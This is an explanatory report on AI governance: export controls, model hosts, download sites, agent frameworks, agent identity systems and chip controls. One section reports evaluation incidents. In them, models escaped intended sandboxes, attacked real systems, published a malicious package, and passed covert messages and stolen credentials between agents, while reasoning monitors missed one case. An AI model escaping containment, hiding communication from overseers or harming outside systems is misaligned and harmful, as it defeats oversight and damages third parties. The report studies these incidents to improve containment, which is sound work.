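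The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. It had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led companies to believe that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

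The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

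It returned with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future frontier models and their safeguards, staff to support its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. One of the four criteria is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which applies the idea of marginal risk to a single flaw. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides could at least have argued about the Amazon report using the same criteria.

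Mythos 5 came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards, because it had few users and the government could approve them by name. Fable had a huge public audience whose nationalities nobody knew. Access control can therefore be precise when the host already knows its users, and it is better to identify them before an emergency order than after one.

The order did show how quickly a host can withdraw a model. No one could have withdrawn Fable if Anthropic had published its weights. The order probably also interrupted Chinese distillation of Fable but, as Uren points out, only by preventing everyone from using it. It gave customers a reason to keep an open model in reserve, because foreign companies that relied on Fable lost it for almost three weeks through no fault of their own. A company running downloaded weights would not have been affected.

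### Companies that host open models

Companies that host open-weight models have the same powers over their customers as Anthropic has over its own. This matters a good deal for a model as large as K3, because running it privately is expensive.

Most users would choose a host because it costs them less than running the model themselves, as a rough calculation shows. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for K3. If each rented for $3 an hour, they would cost about $138,000 a month. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for hosted K3, according to Fortune, so the same money would buy about 9.2 billion output tokens. A company that needs fewer than that each month would save money by using the hosted model, if we ignore the smaller charge for input. Fortune lists lower prices for two other Chinese models, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

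But an attacker may not need a month. One day on the same 64 chips would cost about $4,600, which a criminal group might pay for privacy. Smaller models can run on a single office computer, so hosts probably see much less of their use. Nobody can reliably estimate the share of open-model use that passes through hosts, because private use leaves no public record. OpenRouter's figures can't fill this gap, since they cover only hosted use and a small part of the market.

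How much a host can see also depends on the service it sells. If it runs K3 for customers, it receives their requests and can filter them. If it only rents out machines and customers install K3 themselves, it knows who is paying but doesn't normally see the requests. Some cloud companies sell both services, so a customer may be able to avoid the filters without changing supplier.

Competition between hosts weakens filtering further, since a strict host risks losing customers to rivals. A government could require the same checks from every host on its territory, but this wouldn't bind foreign hosts. K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot could make filters and identity checks a condition of that agreement. This would cover some of the biggest hosts without affecting researchers who run the model privately.

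Customers also have to trust whoever receives their requests. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic thinks one of the users was linked to China's military and was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic says DeepSeek also relayed some customers' requests. Someone who ran Kimi's weights on their own machines would have avoided this. Hosts can help prevent misuse because they can see users' requests, but this also gives honest users a good reason to avoid them.

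### Download sites and copies

Download sites can restrict access to a model before anyone runs it. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to share contact details or wait for approval before they download the weights. The site can also disable a model, as it did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum.

Limiting downloads to approved users can fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from each other. Meta asked sites to take down copies, but people who already had the file could keep sharing it, because it sat on their own computers, where no BitTorrent operator could remove it.

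Removal also has to happen very quickly. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic three days after Fable's release, which is fast for a government. In that time, one such connection could download K3 about 20 times. An American order to Hugging Face would also not remove the file from ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

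Takedowns are probably more useful against altered models than against original releases. Many people who want a model without refusals can't make one and depend on someone else's upload. If the main sites refuse to carry these versions, people need more effort to find a good one and are more likely to download something malicious. But researchers study these versions too, and some people remove refusals for harmless reasons, so a site would have to judge what a model is for with even less information than a host has.

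An approval list also helps after release, even when it hasn't prevented copying, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model can at least write to everyone who downloaded the file through the site.

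## Can control be placed in agent frameworks?

Hosts and download sites cannot restrict someone who runs K3 privately, but the model still only produces text. An agent framework has to turn that text into actions, so a limit in the framework could work for both open and closed models. Whether the limit holds depends on who runs the framework and how carefully they set it up.

### One task, step by step

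Suppose a clinic's IT contractor tells an agent to update an outdated component of the clinic's booking site. The agent's framework runs the model in a loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares frameworks on medical tasks, defines a framework as the three procedures that produce this loop. One selects the model's input, another carries out the model's responses, and the last determines when to stop.

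1. The framework sends the model the instruction, a list of tools and the relevant history. The clinic can set a limit here by leaving out tools and files that the task doesn't need.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command that lists the installed versions. Nothing has happened on the computer yet.
3. The framework checks the proposal against its permissions. It might allow the listing, hold the update until the contractor approves it, and refuse any command that touches patient records.
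4. The framework runs the permitted action, ideally in a sandbox with no route to the rest of the clinic's network.
5. It logs the command and the result, adds the result to the history and starts again. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

These controls vary widely in strength. An instruction in the prompt not to touch patient records is the weakest, because nothing enforces it. A permission check is stronger, but a harmless-looking command such as "run the tests" may start a program that the model has just written. A sandbox restricts that program whatever the command looks like. The experiments with coding agents in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several such limits: no network access for most tasks, a three-minute limit on each command, and a cap of 250 or 300 steps on each task.

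Human approval is hard to scale. If a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, the review takes almost 14 hours. If the framework refers only 2% of actions to a person, the review takes about 17 minutes, but the other 4,900 actions are checked only by the framework's rules.

### What a better framework adds

The framework also affects how much a model can do. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists scores for the same model in different frameworks. The leaderboard's entries for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give these results at the hardest level:

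| Model | Framework | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HAL Generalist Agent | 33.3% | $127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 46.7% | $66 |

Changing the framework from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by more than 35 points and halved the cost. Sonnet 4, which was six months older, did better in Claude Code than Opus 4.5 did in CORE-Agent. The scores are somewhat rough because the benchmark had grading errors. Its creators corrected them, checked the Claude Code result, and declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

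Some frameworks get better results mainly by using more computing power. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a model that, running as a single agent, produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes at a cost of $9. In a fuller framework with several agents, the same model produced a working game from the same prompt in six hours at a cost of $200.

Gaps of this size are common. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of software repairs in one framework and 34% in another. Public frameworks differ in so many ways that such comparisons rarely show which part caused the gap.

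Hu and colleagues started with a minimal agent framework for open-weight models from Qwen and DeepSeek and added parts one at a time. Proper tools for reading and editing files helped reliably, as did sub-agents designed for the specific task. General-purpose sub-agents and automatic compression of the history sometimes made results worse. With the parts combined, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for rebuilding whole programs rose by 6.2 points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 7.4.

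Complex frameworks helped weaker models most with routine repairs, but stronger models gained more on open-ended work. A long network attack is probably closer to open-ended work, so better frameworks would help more with hacking as open models improve. These studies measured ordinary work, not attacks, so this is an inference.

### Why model-based rules miss this

A framework doesn't add to the computing power used in training, so a model below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations stays below it however much a framework improves its performance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports that GPT-4 went from solving 2.7% of one set of software problems to 28.3% with a better framework, yet a rule based on training compute would treat both versions the same.

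*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more broadly against such thresholds. Ball is the OpenAI strategist who later called open weights decelerationist. The paper's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Around the time the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

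Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. A company's duties might begin once its annual spending on AI research reached a set threshold. The rules would cover a developer's frameworks, internal tests and security as well as its models, so they fit companies like Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well, but they are less suited to open weights. A regulator could make a developer test its model in the best available frameworks before release, but anyone can build a better framework afterward, and most people who do so spend far too little to reach the threshold.

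Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, because a regulator can estimate it before a model is finished, but it shouldn't be the last check. A regulator could also retest models as frameworks improve and require developers to name the framework used for each reported score. If a retest showed that a hosted model had become dangerous, its host could restrict access, but if the model's weights had been published, the regulator could only warn defenders.

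### K3 in Claude Code, and the spread of OpenClaw

In July 2026, a blogger who normally used Claude Code with Anthropic's models switched it to Kimi K3. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) describes how he kept his existing setup and sent its requests to K3 through OpenRouter. The model felt slow at first, but within about an hour he stopped noticing the change. The recorded session of 115 requests cost $7.18, and he estimated that the same traffic would have cost $11.96 with Opus 4.8. He still preferred Opus 4.8 for difficult decisions.

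This was one person's trial, but it shows that the model and the framework are separate control points. Permissions enforced on the user's computer can stay in place when the model changes, but filters on Anthropic's servers can't check requests sent to another company's model. A user who dislikes a framework's restrictions can also run the same model in a different framework.

Some combinations of model and framework work poorly. On *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of video post-production, one open Qwen model scored 0.9% in the OpenCode framework and 7.3% in OpenClaw. An attacker might have to try several frameworks, but that is much easier than training a model.

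OpenClaw shows how quickly a framework can spread. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and works with Claude, GPT or DeepSeek models. By 2 March 2026, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it 247,000 times and made 47,700 editable copies. Its licence lets anyone change and redistribute it. Tencent and Z.AI announced services based on it.

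OpenClaw needs access to email, calendars and files to be useful, so its mistakes can do serious damage. In March, China's government moved to curb its use, which some headlines called a ban. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Several had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that the prohibition extended to some employees' personal phones on the company's network. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central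 bank issued its own warning.

These measures applied to workplaces, not to the general public. Local governments in several Chinese technology centres even announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw.

### Who can be made to keep the limits?

An employer can best enforce limits on an agent. It owns the computers, can stop staff from changing the settings, and can keep logs where the agent can't alter them. A government can require banks and public bodies to enforce such limits, as China did. Employers also have a reason to comply because they are liable for damage.

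Vendors have less control, and how much depends on where their software runs. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the customer can't remove its restrictions. If it runs on the customer's computer, a determined customer can modify or replace it, but many people will keep the default settings. Defaults are therefore a sensible target for regulation. When OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August 2026, its sandbox was still off by default. Requiring sandboxes to be on by default would protect many careless users with little inconvenience to skilled ones.

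Controls in an agent framework wouldn't stop someone who runs open weights in open-source software and wants to remove them. That person can delete the approval step or write a new framework without one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, found that a minimal framework with well-chosen tools performs nearly as well as a full-featured one. So removing OpenClaw from GitHub would achieve little, even if no other copies existed. A private agent doesn't necessarily need expensive hardware either. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a framework meant to let open models with 2 and 4 billion parameters complete real tasks on a Windows computer, though models that small can do much less than K3.

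### When the limits failed

Even organisations that want limits can get them wrong. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their testing partners disclosed several cases in which models reached real systems during simulated hacking exercises.

| Test | Intended limit | What went wrong | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | No internet access | Models exploited flaws in a shared service that could reach the internet | A security alert |
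| Anthropic's tests with a partner | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open | A review of old records |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Irregular's notice to OpenAI |
| AISI's tests | Internet for tools, attacks only inside a simulated network | Models used outside accounts and services, without clear rules on internet use | Monitoring of data transfers |

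Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest example of bad configuration. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

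OpenAI's case was different because its models broke through a barrier that was supposed to work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither. A team saw signs of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and the agents soon got out again. They then broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, nine days after an agent shared stolen Hugging Face credentials with the others.

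So a log is useful only if someone understands it in time. Rules for when an agent should stop also matter. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. A tighter limit on effort might have ended many of those attempts earlier.

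AISI's response was faster. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI began its test on 25 July, detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The surrounding software is only partly to blame for this. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, but revised that view in September after a longer investigation. Mythos 5 had kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence against this. In reruns, it usually carried on even when Anthropic made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

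The company also tested whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked all three. The checks in Claude Code's automatic mode, which judge an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. A monitor should therefore judge an agent's actions separately from the agent's explanations of them.

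Stout argues that the leading laboratories should show they can contain their own agents before they ask governments to restrict open models. The demand is reasonable, but the incidents don't make open weights safer. The laboratories had switched off some safeguards for testing, and someone who downloads a model can do the same permanently. If specialist teams misconfigured their sandboxes, an ordinary company probably will too.

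### Admitting only identified agents

Other organisations can set conditions that the agent's owner can't delete. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agent that would govern how it interacts with other people and services.

- Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link doesn't have to be public.
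- An agent ID marks one running agent. It can carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent may use or whether a person reviews its actions.
- An agent channel is a separate entrance to a website or service, where the operator can apply special rules or shut out agents during an emergency without shutting out people.

Suppose the clinic's agent orders medical supplies. The supplier checks that the agent's ID is genuine and backed by a registered clinic, then accepts the order. If the agent starts placing hundreds of false orders, the supplier can block that ID and ask whoever holds the identity records to help find the owner. This works even if the clinic runs K3 on its own hardware, because the ID is tied to the clinic rather than the model.

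Some of the technical parts exist. Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove its identity cryptographically to any site it visits, according to Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a project to develop guidance on identity and permissions for agents, but the proposal would not require anyone to use that guidance. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would adapt existing login standards such as OAuth and examine how to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who gave it permission.

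Identification works only if services refuse agents that don't provide it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file listing what agents may do on a website, but compliance is voluntary. The file is meant to coordinate agents willing to follow the rules, so that websites can concentrate on blocking the rest. An agent can still pose as a person and use a website the ordinary way, and Chan and colleagues note that the usual tests for telling people from machines are unreliable.

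Banks have an easier job because they already verify every customer. To move money, an agent needs access to somebody's account, whatever software it runs on. Payment companies could add rules for agents at that point. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that PayPal, Google and Amazon have launched systems that let agents make purchases. But an ID check doesn't stop an agent that breaks in or uses someone else's identity. The models that attacked Hugging Face used real users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet.

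*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor searches its records for that text to find the account. In a more robust version, the text stays recognisable after paraphrasing, and filtering it out or replacing it makes the agent worse at its task. This could work well for agents that use hosted models, but not for agents that use privately run weights, because no vendor has the records to search.

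### Privacy and the cost to small developers

An ID that makes an agent accountable can also reveal a lot about its owner. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth targeting. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and disclose it only when necessary, for example in a legal case. This is better than showing the owner's identity to every website, but the intermediary's records would also attract attackers.

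Cloudflare describes an alternative developed with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a user can vouch for them by issuing an anonymous token, which their agent can present elsewhere. This suits services that only want to keep out mass-produced fake accounts. It is less useful after a serious crime, because the more anonymous the token is, the less it helps to find the owner.

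Small developers could also lose out. A large company can pay for certification and negotiate with each major website, while a programmer who builds an agent around an open model may be blocked from all of them. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its shop, and anti-bot checks have stopped agents even on partner sites such as Walmart's. A two-person company will have more trouble getting access than Meta. Certification can also fail to show who is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with one well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

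The fairest arrangement would match the identity check to the action. Reading a public page should require no identification, and posting a comment should require only an anonymous token. Moving money or renting large amounts of computing power could require a verified owner, through the checks that banks and cloud companies already do. If the standard were open and free, a small developer could meet it without making a deal with each website, and someone running an open-weight model at home could qualify on the same terms as an OpenAI customer.

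## Can control be placed on hardware?

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can delete every limit in the agent framework, but they still need chips. Chips are also easier to control than weights, because few companies make the advanced ones, officials can count and intercept them, and nobody can copy them like a file.

A government can use chip controls to limit who trains models or who runs them. Anyone who downloads published weights does not need to train the model. Controls on large clusters can therefore affect which open models developers build next, but they do little to limit the use of existing ones. To limit that use, a government would have to control groups of a few dozen chips, or single chips for small models.

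### How many chips does a model need?

The chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory, so running it takes a minimum number of chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each.

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the later H200 has 141. Holding 1,400 gigabytes of weights would therefore take at least 18 H100s or 10 H200s. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 H100s or 12 H200s, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three H100 servers or two H200 servers.

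Renting them is affordable for a small company or a criminal group. At $3 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for hosting, K3 would cost:

| Setup | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely enough memory for the weights | 18 H100s | $54 | $1,296 |
| Three full servers | 24 H100s | $72 | $1,728 |
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 | $192 | $4,608 |

Training takes far more. K3's training probably used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that:

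10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds of work for one chip, or about 290,000 days

About 3,200 chips could finish this training in three months, while the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running K3 would take more than 12 years. A rule that limited a company to a few hundred chips could keep it from training a model like K3, but the company could still run several copies of K3.

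### Capabilities on consumer cards

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in four bits. It fits on one gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some left over for the text it is processing. A government would have to license home computers to control this kind of use.

Small models are weaker than K3, but they reach a given level of ability soon after frontier models do. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag on real-world tasks may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. If hacking followed the same pattern, models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would run on a gaming card between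 October 2026 and April 2027. Hacking may well take longer, because open models of any size have lagged further behind in network attacks than on general benchmarks.

Running models has quickly become cheaper too. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper by the Brazilian government adviser Vinicius Santana Gomes, cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware became about 30% cheaper each year, which alone would only have halved the cost. Most of the fall must therefore have come from smaller models, better software and competition between hosts, and chip controls don't affect any of these. A limit set at the number of chips a dangerous model needs today would be too high a year or two later.

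### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Trump relaxed the restrictions in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made this a rule in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now considers licence applications for these sales individually, instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

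The rule's conditions cover remote users as well as buyers. The Federal Register text requires the recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

Far fewer chips arrived than the department approved. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, cites House committee figures showing that the department approved 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had applied to ship. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached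 China. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 each. Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping H200s to China.

Critics objected to the approvals because 272,000 of the chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former official, doubted that the department had reviewed the licences seriously. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the committee's figures are for approvals.

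China's government also kept the number of deliveries small. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing allowed in a limited number of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that each company had to keep most of its licensed chips outside the mainland.

Whether 10,000 H200s is a small number depends on their use. They might be too few for a frontier developer's next training run, but they could form 156 clusters of the size Moonshot recommends for K3.

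Congress may soon tighten the controls again. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses remote access.
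- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China. In one case that Gomes cites, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that hid the chips' destination. At around $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,300 chips, enough to train a model like K3 in under two months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Known cases can't show the total, because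 successful smugglers leave few records.

The largest allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays claims that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to send hundreds of thousands of advanced processors to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors are investigating and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

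Chinese companies didn't always need to smuggle in chips, because they could rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that companies such as Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

Lawful chip rental was hard to distinguish from an unlicensed sale. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even for use outside China. A Malaysian company could still buy chips for itself and rent them to a Chinese customer.

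This distinction matters for the White House's allegation in July that Moonshot developed K3 using Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. If a Thai company owned the servers and rented them out, the arrangement may have been legal at the time. If someone bought them on Moonshot's behalf, the seller probably needed a licence.

The Commerce Department restricted chip rental in a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The rule also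 deleted the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights, so American export policy now relies even more on controlling chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in American export rules. TechCrunch estimates this at about 750 H100s or H200s. The 64 chips recommended for K3 come to about a twelfth of that, so the rule does not cover small rentals. By the same calculation as before, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold is therefore a reasonably good way to separate a competitive training run from ordinary use of a finished model.

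Developers could still try to stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators, because the rule adds up computing power only within one data centre or across linked ones. Spreading one training run over distant sites is slow, but a company could easily use them for fine-tuning or for generating training data. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat is much less effective against operators that already have all the chips they need than against those that want more.

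Moonshot's decision to drop its Indonesian chip deal is some evidence that the rule works. But enforcement also depends on an administration that is divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. According to Inquisitr, the Commerce Department had delayed action for about a year, partly because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, worried about trade tensions with China.

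### Do the controls delay Chinese developers or help Chinese chipmakers?

The argument for delay is that Chinese developers would train more and larger models if they could buy any chips they wanted. According to Epoch AI's 2025 data, which Gomes cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, a fifth of the American amount. The 5% figure that DeepSeek's founder gave investors probably measures something different, but both indicate a serious shortage. The applications to ship 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese companies don't think domestic chips are good enough, though applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get.

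Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang told Trump that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the concern is reasonable. A Chinese chipmaker that sells to Alibaba and Tencent can use their money and their engineers' feedback to improve its next chip. James reports that domestic chips have already taken over the Chinese market. Once those chips are good enough, Washington loses its influence over Chinese developers, and China could supply other countries that want to avoid American conditions.

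Domestic chipmakers' market share is weak evidence of quality, though, because both governments kept Nvidia's better chips out. Washington approved hundreds of thousands of H200 chips, but Beijing let in only a few, which suggests that looser controls wouldn't stop substitution. China's government seems to want its own chip industry whatever the United States allows. If so, stricter American controls cause less substitution than Nvidia says.

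Sastry and colleagues expected that companies without access would at first smuggle chips, rent them, or use ones the controls didn't cover, and would later learn to do more with larger numbers of weaker chips. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, an open model from January 2025 that rivalled leading closed models despite the restrictions. R1 shows that controls can't prevent a capable model, but they may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek might have trained a better model with more chips. R1 is also poor evidence for substitution because DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips.

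The open model K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind the closed frontier in general ability and about five months behind in hacking. These delays are short, but they don't show whether the controls failed either, because nobody knows how far behind Moonshot would have been without them.

The value of the delay depends on how long Chinese chips take to catch up. If they remain several years behind, controls that slow Chinese training also slow the leading open models, which gives defenders a few years to prepare. If Chinese chips become competitive within a year or two, the United States will have given up sales and influence for a short delay. The MATCH Act aims to keep Chinese chips behind by restricting the foreign machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced ones. Its sponsors had to weaken it, replacing a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that the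 company get American permission.

Chip controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish weights, since other companies can then serve the customers that a developer like Moonshot lacks the chips to serve. A chip shortage gives developers more reason to distil American models, which takes less computing power than developing the same skills independently. Controls meant to slow Chinese AI could therefore lead to fewer strong Chinese models, but a larger share of them with published weights.

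### How would a chip prove where it is?

A smuggled chip could reveal itself if somebody regularly checked its location. The strictest method uses the time that a signal takes to travel.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

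Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than:

maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be in Singapore. If it answers a server there in 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster through the fibre. The smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer in Singapore, so the chip has to protect the key from someone who can take the chip apart.

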